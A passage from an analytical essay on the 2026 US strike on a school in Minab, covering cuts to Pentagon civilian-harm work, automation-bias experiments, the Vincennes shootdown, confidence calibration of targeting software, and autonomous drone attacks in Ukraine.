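In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general documented the decline of this work in an evaluation of how far the department had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026). The evaluation covered all 133 actions and 11 objectives in the plan rather than any particular strike. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September it had fully completed none.

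Hiring had been slow, and coordination was poor. A steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and even then some entries named only "combatant commands" without saying which ones. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed to abolish or shrink parts of the programme. The inspector general found that Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, but the programme had lost funding and staff anyway, and the committee had stopped meeting. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

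Two of the losses bear directly on threat categories. The Army stopped paying for instructors in red teaming, in which an independent group challenges a plan and its assumptions. The 2022 plan intended red teams to help prevent the misidentification of targets, and they were among the few people whose job was to question a target's label. The Army also stopped funding a department-wide database of civilian-harm incidents. Three of its five test versions were finished, and it was due to start on 1 October 2025, five months before the strike. The database might have helped staff see afterwards whether certain kinds of record were repeatedly wrong, though it would not have corrected the Minab record beforehand.

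The missing database soon had consequences. The Intercept reported that on the day the review came out, the top American commander in the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

The unfinished database could have helped staff check such reports. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre still called the review a "whitewash" that played down how much of the work had been lost. The department's policy chief, by contrast, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law on civilian casualties, and the Joint Staff disputed several findings without offering new evidence, according to the inspector general.

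### A UN finding and an unpublished inquiry

On 17 September 2026 the UN mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible for the strike, which it called an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the school, which it described as clearly identifiable. It said the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission investigates but does not try cases. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the White House said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had achieved nothing for human rights.

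Awareness is the hard part of that finding to establish. If the people who approved the strike saw only a definite code and good coordinates, they may have had no doubts about the target. The 2019 remarks make it difficult to claim that the American military as a whole knew nothing, but one analyst's knowledge does not show what a commander knew in 2026. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle this, since investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

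The Pentagon has not published its full report on the strike. Some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and by early March a preliminary review had reached the same conclusion. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it at least until after the midterm elections. The House and Senate were both considering provisions to force its release. On 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, officials admitted the mistake the next day and explained the chain of errors to Congress within three months.

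### Was it the software, the people, or a task nobody had?

Soon after the strike, some people suspected Claude Gov, Anthropic's language model for government use, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public. No official account in the Bloomberg investigation blames a language model for choosing the school. The case against Maven is narrower: it sped up the drafting of the target list, and some staff trusted it to do a check that it did not do. But the label was wrong long before Maven became central to American targeting, and staff working with paper files would have received the same record. Nobody can say whether a slower staff would have used the extra time to examine the building. The strike was also not a test of autonomous weapons, because people approved it.

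Crootof argues that the fault lies with the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, not with the technology. She wrote in April, before most of the details were out, and later evidence of the staff cuts and the pressure for a huge first assault supports her. Named officials made or allowed those choices. But the cuts cannot explain the whole failure, because they began in 2025 and the label had been wrong since about 2017. It stayed wrong from 2022 to early 2025, while the Pentagon was hiring people to protect civilians and giving them a role in its procedures.

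Nobody seems to have had a reason to check whether this label was still true, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had formal duties over the records and American doctrine makes everyone from commanders to weapons operators responsible for precautions. The analyst could record the change without notifying the database staff. Central Command could use the record without asking how old it was, and the civilian-harm team could do nothing about a target it never saw. These gaps explain why the error lasted so long better than either Maven or the cuts do, while the cuts and the rush help explain why the last chances to catch it failed. The gaps should not become an excuse, because somebody decided to leave the civilian-harm staff out, and somebody could have connected the two systems.

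Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often it raised false alarms. The staff who expected Maven to catch stale records in February may now be partly right. A warning can keep a school off one target list, but the school will come back on the next list unless someone also corrects the database record.

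## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The Central Command staff who took the lack of a warning about the Minab site as reassurance made what psychologists call an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Both are forms of automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

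The case for keeping human operators depends on their catching some of the software's errors. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats over-reliance on machines as a greater danger than the machines themselves. If that is right, a person in the loop may correct very little. A few experiments have tried to measure how much people correct.

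### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether the aircraft, shown on a screen, was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten test aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

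After each answer, the cadets usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from an invented "AI algorithm" or "human analyst", which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Whether the recommendation was right was random. In about one round in nine, the cadets got no advice and were told that their team could not reach them.

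The comparison group was 702 civilians who had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results come from the easy rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of the easy rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so the rates are about twice as high in the rounds where it could mislead. Kahn and colleagues put these rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

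The researchers suggest that military training and teaching about AI explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians, where guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference in skill could explain some of the gap. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. Men also made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians, and the cadets took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common.

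Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's quality. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the description carried no information about accuracy. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which in an army often comes from the people who built or bought the system.

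### Did people really reject good advice 45% of the time?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of civilians' rounds. They conclude that both groups were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice.

Their counts do not support that conclusion. The percentages are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was wrong, and "rejecting" advice means only that the participant did not change the answer. If a cadet identified the aircraft correctly and then received advice that agreed, the round apparently counts as a rejection. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 rounds, and the advice was right in about 258. If the cadets overruled the algorithm in all 229, they must have misidentified the aircraft at first in almost nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe given their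 practice scores.

The real rate can be roughly estimated by assuming that participants' first answers in the easy rounds were as good as in practice. The cadets would then have been wrong at first in about 59 of the 258 rounds with right advice, and would have accepted the correction in about 29, or half. The civilians would have been wrong in about 382 of 796 rounds and accepted the correction in 78, or a fifth. The figure for cadets could easily be a third or two thirds, because it depends on how chance divided the advice. Still, the estimate suggests that the cadets were less averse to the algorithm than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this, but they concluded that the data showed no difference.

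Under the same assumption, of 100 wrong recommendations to cadets, about 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made, and about eight would lead a cadet to abandon a right answer. The researchers count only the eight as automation bias, but a targeting staff would act on all 31. For civilians the figures are about 48 and 18. Most of the errors that got past the cadets would therefore have done so because the cadet and the algorithm made the same mistake. Skill at the task and evidence that the machine lacks both prevent this, but warning people about automation bias doesn't.

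The cadets probably showed less automation bias than officers would in a war. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds sees the system's answer first and may never form his own. The advice was also wrong half the time, so cadets who compared it with the aircraft had reason to distrust it. Officers mostly work with systems that are right far more often. The cadets faced no consequences for mistakes, which could have made them either careless or relaxed. They were also about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers.

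The experiment could only measure errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants who received no advice gave one answer and moved on, so nobody could miss something because the algorithm had not raised it. The staff who expected Maven to flag old records made that kind of error, called an error of omission.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The 702 civilians were among about 9,000 adults who did the same task for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

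Researchers scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with software. The chance that someone changed an answer on the algorithm's advice was about 20% for those with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

The rise is better supported than the fall, because very few people had high scores. Only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% seems to be the value of the fitted curve at a perfect score of 1. But the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%, close to the rate for people who know nothing about AI.

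The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and the West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale. If knowledge of AI decided how much people rely on it, the cadets should have been among the most reliant. But they relied on it less than the civilians did, and their AI background did not significantly predict automation bias in the later study. Other factors probably mattered more, such as the cadets' skill at the task or how carefully they did it.

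Horowitz and Kahn found that participants who got no practice aircraft right changed their answers on the algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is more direct evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, because it measures whether people followed the right advice rather than how often they followed advice.

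### Why accurate machines are harder to check

The better a machine is, the more its users tend to miss its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found consistently across experiments that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a force that improves its software may end up with fewer errors in total but catch a smaller share of them.

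How much a reviewer adds depends on the share of wrong nominations they catch and the share of sound ones they reject. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. An attentive reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the sound ones. A passive reviewer catches 10% and rejects 1%.

| | No review | Attentive reviewer | Passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
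| Wrong nominations rejected | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| Nominations approved | 1,000 | 895 | 981 |
| Wrong among those approved | 100 (10%) | 40 (4.5%) | 90 (9.2%) |

Both reviewers are in the loop and sign every approval. The attentive one removes more than half of the errors, but the passive one lowers the share of wrong targets by less than one percentage point.

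The general rule is that a review multiplies the odds that an approved nomination is wrong by

(1 − share of wrong nominations caught) ÷ (1 − share of sound nominations rejected)

The attentive reviewer multiplies the odds that a target is wrong by 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, and the passive one by 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91. A reviewer who rejects 10% of targets regardless of merit looks strict but multiplies the odds by one, so 10% of the approved targets are still wrong.

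The attentive reviewer also rejects 45 sound nominations. These are real military targets, and some of them will go on to do harm. When the question is whether a building is a workshop or a school, most people would accept leaving 45 workshops unstruck to spare 60 buildings that are not military. A crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles might not accept the same trade.

Now suppose engineers improve the software so that only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, while the attentive reviewer works as before. The reviewer catches six wrong nominations and rejects about 50 sound ones, so the share of objections that are justified falls from 57% with the old software to about 11%. Colleagues who check the objections will mostly find that the software was right, and a commander may well conclude that the reviewer is slowing the work for nothing. The reviewer may come to agree and start to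 approve more readily. This is one plausible way that accurate automation makes reviewers passive, even if no one is lazy.

### Soldiers with a threat estimate in view

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested 36 active-duty American soldiers in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a uniformed figure walked towards the soldier along a street, and the soldier had to call it friendly or enemy from its camouflage, which could blend the friendly and enemy patterns. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

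A box marked the approaching figure in every trial. In two of the three blocks, a simulated AI also displayed how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers expected it to reduce errors, particularly with the dots, because people understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage.

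The study found little evidence that the type of display affected how often soldiers misjudged the figures. The soldiers misjudged 48% of the figures whose camouflage was an almost even blend and 27% of those with an unmixed pattern.

The estimate did seem to change which errors the soldiers made. Without it, they were cautious about saying "enemy". For figures with an unmixed pattern that started far away, 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. Gardony and colleagues attribute the caution to training against friendly fire. The share of wrong "enemy" calls rose to 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. When the figures started closer, the soldiers stayed cautious with or without the estimate.

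This is one result for one kind of target, from a small sample with wide margins of error, and a programming mistake delayed the distant figures by about a second. But a force that tested such a display only by counting total errors could miss the effect, because the total hardly changed.

### Did the Vincennes crew overrule a machine that was right?

The crew of USS Vincennes were fighting Iranian gunboats when they shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion because they believe the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

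The official inquiry, in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports only part of that claim. Aegis did have accurate flight data, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked. People did the identifying, and it went wrong in several steps:

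1. The crew first listed the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile". Had nobody ever called it a fighter, Crowe thought, it would have kept that label and the crew would probably have acted no differently.
2. An operator checked the aircraft's transponder, which answers radio queries with a code. He had selected the airliner on his console, but his equipment kept listening near the airport for almost 90 seconds, because its range setting did not move with the target. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He announced an F-14.
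3. An officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, and the sailor found nothing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late.
4. Less than a minute before the captain decided to fire, another operator began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit.
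5. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. He said later that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude as it changed.

The machine gave no verdict, so none of these steps shows a crew rejecting a correct one. Step 2 is closer to automation bias, because the operator accepted a readout without asking which aircraft it came from. Step 4 was a misreading, and step 5 was misplaced trust in a person.

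Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. The system would have been a better guide to altitude than the crew was. But the crew had entered the aircraft into it as an F-14, so an automatic weapon that acted on that entry would have had the same wrong category as the captain.

General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the altitude report "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else that pointed to an attack. The inquiry found no confusion over track numbers, because no two aircraft had the airliner's number at the same time. That doesn't quite rule out Ding's suggestion that the number passed from the airliner to another aircraft.

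The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* quotes officials who said that the radars of two nearby American frigates had shown the airliner level or climbing, which could have contradicted the report of a descent. On the Vincennes, three other crew members backed the operator who reported the descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

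**Training.** *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence systems to recommend training, better design and better procedures. Accidents can show how people come to trust a machine too much, but not how many errors a particular course would prevent. The West Point result fits the idea that military education helps, as does the finding that people who did badly in practice used advice better if they knew more about AI. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to take a course or go without it. The evidence for practice at the task itself is a little better, because people with higher practice scores followed advice less readily. However, the cadets' scores did not predict automation bias once the researchers accounted for other differences.

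Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Similarly, the bar and dots in Gardony's study showed soldiers the software's actual uncertainty but did not make them more accurate.

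After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe asked for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much like the one Jaffe had wanted for Aegis crews. The case makes the need obvious, but the recommendation was untested. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's is also promising, but the West Point experiment cannot show that it works, because every participant did it.

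**Workload.** In the 9,000-person experiment, people were three or four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the result does not show how much a few more seconds would help.

The ship-sorting study by Schulze and colleagues incidentally tested a simple aid. In the training round, participants had the classification rules in front of them and rated the work as easier by about 19 points on a 500-point scale. Their accuracy was not measurably better than in later rounds, when they worked from memory, but the training round always came first, so practice may have hidden a benefit. After each round, participants also answered true-or-false questions about the situation. They got only 57% to 67% right and were overconfident, even though they had classified most of the ships correctly. A person can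 apply a rule well and still understand the situation poorly, and an operator would need that understanding to notice that the rule had stopped working.

**Second checks.** The inquiry into the Vincennes recommended that a senior officer confirm critical reports, such as one of falling altitude, when the captain is about to fire. This would have taken the adviser one glance at his console. The reason for the measure is clear, but the inquiry reported no trial of it. The check works only if the second person looks at the data rather than asking the first person.

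All of these measures depend on the reviewer having something to compare with the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their accuracy analysis because a hidden feature kept participants from verifying the advice. A planner who has a database code and coordinates but no recent image of the building is in the same position. More training or time will do little for that planner without the image.

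## Can an automated pipeline correct its own categories?

A targeting pipeline links the databases, sensors, software and approvals that take a target from detection to attack. Its software could compare every site on file with the newest satellite image each week, flag those that look different, and give the planner the recent image. Few staffs could spare the analysts to do this by hand. The painted walls and football pitch in Minab would probably have been easy to detect.

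The argument for letting machines do more of the correcting starts with the number of targets. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect a war between large armies to produce thousands of targets a day. Software can scan sensor feeds for all of them without tiring. It is also more consistent than exhausted analysts, who may disagree about the same truck. A program with fixed settings gives the same image the same score every time, so its mistakes tend to form patterns that people can look for.

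Software can also store the image, score and program version behind every label, whereas the unwritten corrections that Baker credits analysts with leave no such record. Engineers can use these records to run a test that no human staff could undergo: they change a rule, run last month's images through the new version and see which labels change before anyone fires. If the change is right, every unit that uses the software gets it.

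David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a University of Birmingham commission that in 2014 doubted that autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. He now thinks that software could make ethically better choices than people at critical moments, according to Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*, which relays an interview in The Guardian. Drone operators already ask whether a target is lawful, whether civilians will die and whether the identification is right. Omand wants to put those questions into a form that a machine can apply, with people keeping some kind of control.

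Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, reply that they see no evidence of such a benefit in actual wars. Precise identification does little good, they argue, if the volume and speed of attacks leave no time to catch mistakes. In April, they thought it increasingly certain that a language model had picked the Minab school as a target, but no official account in the later Bloomberg investigation supports this. Neither Omand nor his critics have a count of wrong strikes with and without the software, so the case depends on whether engineers have methods that reveal when a category has gone wrong.

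### What a score of 0.9 promises

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each detection. In a neural network, the last step converts the raw numbers for each possible class into shares that add up to one, and people read the largest share as a probability. That calculation does not guarantee that detections scored at 0.9 are right nine times in ten, as they would be if the scores were calibrated.

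Suppose a pipeline scores 1,000 detections at 0.9, and 820 prove right. A commander would expect 100 errors, but there are 180. The software cannot find the extra errors by itself, because wrong detections have the same score as right ones. Someone has to supply independent ground truth, because checking the detections against the database the labels came from could hide the errors.

Engineers usually summarise such gaps in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort detections into bins by score, take the gap in each bin regardless of its direction, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

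expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin × |share right − average score|)

If another 3,000 detections are scored at 0.6 and 1,740 of them (58%) are right, the gap between score and accuracy for that group is 0.02. The overall error is then (1,000 × 0.08 + 3,000 × 0.02) ÷ 4,000 = 0.035. That average is low mostly because of detections that nobody would attack on the strength of the score. For targeting, the gap at the scores that trigger an attack matters more. A low average also doesn't prove that software is useful, because a program that gave every object the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a tank from a tractor.

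Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a measured gap between scores and accuracy. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before they are converted to scores. In a two-class version of the example, dividing by about 1.45 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.82. The same 180 detections are still wrong, but a rule to act only on scores of 0.9 or above now excludes all 1,000 detections.

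Other repairs adjust the scores more flexibly, but they can backfire. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared several on radar images from a database built for recognising military targets. Two established methods improved the scores little or made them worse.

### Clouds, snow and the second video

A model that is well calibrated in good conditions may be poorly calibrated in bad ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean pictures, the models were right about 84% of the time, and their calibration errors averaged between 0.03 and 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered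 the whole picture and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when cloud hides the ground. A usable model would become less confident as the view disappeared, but almost all of these became more overconfident. Temperature scaling did not help, because the researchers fitted it on clean pictures, as a force would have to do before a war. For models trained on satellite and aerial images, the average calibration error at the third cloud grade was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. Another method roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean pictures.

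Models trained on satellite and aerial images did no better on clean pictures than models trained on ordinary photographs, and they were more overconfident once conditions worsened. A model's calibration rank on clean pictures also barely predicted its rank under cloud. Buyers will seldom find either problem in the published descriptions. Lehmann and colleagues found no calibration measure reported in the 152 papers they searched that introduced models of this kind.

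The clouds were simulated, the images were civilian, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of each model, so a military system retrained from end to end might hold up better. Battlefield images give some reason to doubt that it would hold up everywhere. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran one classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They had not trained the classifier for the task and were not trying to build a good one. Even so, a force that had tested it only on the first and third videos would have expected it to be right more than 80% of the time on the second.

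The researchers mainly wanted to find out automatically why a classifier fails. Their method groups test images by surroundings, and a language model that can read images then describes each group in a few words, so that an engineer can see whether the mistakes cluster in, say, snow. The method identified snow, rain and blur that the researchers had added to pictures of dogs. The descriptions overlapped for images of military vehicles, partly because the surroundings varied less, and the researchers do not consider the method ready to replace manual checks.

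Changed conditions can also make software miss things. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of road-scene detectors. In one, a detector's errors on unfamiliar road images were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration made a detector's confidence match its accuracy again on foggy streets, but the detector still located objects less well. A force could not discover such misses by reviewing its strikes.

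### Alarms, referrals and random checks

An input alarm warns that new sensor data differ from the data the software was trained on. The software's own confidence is a poor signal for this alarm. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested it on images that had been darkened, blurred or otherwise disturbed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictor's confidence scored at most 0.543 at telling disturbed images from normal ones. A separate score, from a model trained on how normal scenes look and develop, did much better, and using it in the calibration cut the combined error from 27.0 to 11.2.

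A pipeline can watch for fog, snow or a failing camera if it includes a second system to do so. But that system reacts only to unfamiliar images, so it would miss a workshop that had become a trade school with the same roof, or fighters who had moved into market traffic.

Lowrance and colleagues propose that software refer doubtful cases to people. Their controller combines the software's confidence in a detection with the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. Each input can be low, moderate or high, which makes nine rules. A person must verify every step when both are low, while the software handles everything up to the final authorisation when both are high. A person always gives that authorisation. Near the boundaries between levels, the controller blends neighbouring rules so that the change is gradual. The controller is still only a design, and Lowrance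 and colleagues say it should now be tested.

The design depends on accurate confidence scores. If the controller passes detections scored at 0.9 without inspection, the commander who accepted 100 mistakes in 1,000 gets 180. Lehmann and colleagues tested a simple form of referral by setting aside the 10% of pictures with each model's lowest confidence scores. On clean pictures, this made the models more accurate on the rest. The benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because the models gave their mistakes high confidence scores.

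With the dial, a commander may well ask for the least checking when the scores are least reliable. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops, and smoke, wreckage and deception are likely to be at their worst in such a battle. The officer who gives the final authorisation would then receive targets that no analyst had inspected, and would have little reason to doubt any of them.

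Because confident mistakes never reach the analysts' queue, some checks have to be random. Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check raw sensor data without cues from the software, since that is the only way to catch targets it has missed. Detections the software has made with confidence also need random checks. By the earlier audit formula, about 105 randomly chosen checks would have a four-in-five chance of revealing the gap in the example. Automation has an advantage over a human staff here because its records let a program sample from every decision it has made, including decisions not to flag something, but the program cannot supply the correct answers.

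### Who labels the battlefield data?

When a check finds a mistake, engineers can add the misclassified example to the training data and retrain the model. Lowrance and colleagues give the case of a classifier trained on summer pictures of vehicles in the open that must then identify half-hidden vehicles in winter. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, confirmed that targeting models in Delta, the country's command-and-control platform, were being trained on battlefield data, Küsters and Conradie report.

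Retraining improves a category only if the new examples are labelled correctly, and human labelling is slow and expensive. The software can instead label new images itself and keep the labels it is most confident about. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection software, this feeds mistakes back into the model and multiplies false alarms when its confidence scores are inaccurate. In the example, engineers would add 1,000 new "threats" to the training data, 180 of them false, and the next version would probably score similar objects higher. Methods for recalibrating without new labels mostly use labelled data from the old setting in place of data from the new one, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

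Drone footage probably gives good labels for armoured vehicles, since anyone watching can recognise a burning tank, but rarely for men in civilian clothes. If the army labels these men by assumption, as the American military did in Operation Haymaker, retraining will teach the software that assumption. Retraining on the same database could therefore improve a system's recognition of vehicles while reinforcing its errors about people.

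Drones also send back footage only while their links work. AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Unless another drone is watching, these flights leave the least evidence, even though the software makes the most decisions on them. Training data gathered this way will underrepresent heavy jamming and whatever the enemy does during it.

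Some systems could keep learning after deployment without waiting for engineers, but they are hard to certify, as Islamabad researcher Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Most AI systems are static, so testers can expose them to known situations, measure how they do and tell commanders where they are weak. If a system keeps learning, its certificate describes only the version that was tested, and after a month of fighting the weapon may respond differently to the same image. Two copies that fought in different places may also classify the same image differently, and automation would then lose the single standard that makes it attractive.

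An opponent can exploit this because the system learns partly from what the opponent shows it. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what the system observes. A learning system exposed to the recorded engine noise that fooled the sensors in Laos might have changed which sounds it classified as trucks.

Engineers can avoid much of this by collecting data from the field, retraining a copy, and testing it against old and new cases before releasing it. That takes time, and the static version keeps making its known mistakes in the meantime. How long a force should wait depends on how fast the enemy is adapting and how much harm each mistake does. The right wait would differ between a jammed interceptor that misses an attack drone and a weapon that looks for people.

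### The drone at the gas station

Neither of the best-known autonomous attacks of 2026 involved a weapon that learned in use, as Areej points out, but they raise the question of what anyone can learn afterwards. According to a 10 June report whose source was the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent out ten "Terminator" drones that lost or gave up their communications link, then found and attacked targets by themselves, killing Russian soldiers. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, adds that no deaths from the Crimea attacks had been reported by late August. If both accounts are right, Kokhanovskyy was describing a different operation, but a developer's claim about his own field needs more support than this one has had.

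The evidence about the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July a small Molniya drone exploded by a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told the New York Times that it had flown in a group of about six drones, none of which sent out radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said one of the computers was unencrypted, so experts could see terrain pictures for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

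The retellings of this one investigation disagree about how much people decided:

- Meduza writes that an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out an object there, such as propane tanks.
- International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* has operators send it only towards the "general vicinity" of the station.
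- War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls it a fully autonomous drone and a weapon with no human involvement.
- Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* cites Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, who says that Russian technology of this sort is not autonomous at every stage of an operation.

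The first version fits the recovered terrain pictures best, since someone had to load a route. In that version, the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon system because it selected the object to attack after its last contact with a person. But a person had already decided that this gas station was a place to attack, and better software on the drone would not have changed that. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this, and the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

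According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there without reaching the propane tanks. If so, the software may have recognised its target correctly but steered badly, and the strike shows little about how often such drones confuse one object with another.

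The case shows how little the attacker can find out. A drone without an antenna cannot send a picture of what it is about to hit, and the explosion usually destroys its memory. The people who launched it may learn from news reports or a satellite image that something burned at the station, but they would not learn from the drone whether it had chosen the tanks, a parked car or a wall. The Ukrainians had the wreckage, the code, the dead and their families, so the side that was attacked had the best evidence of how the drone performed.

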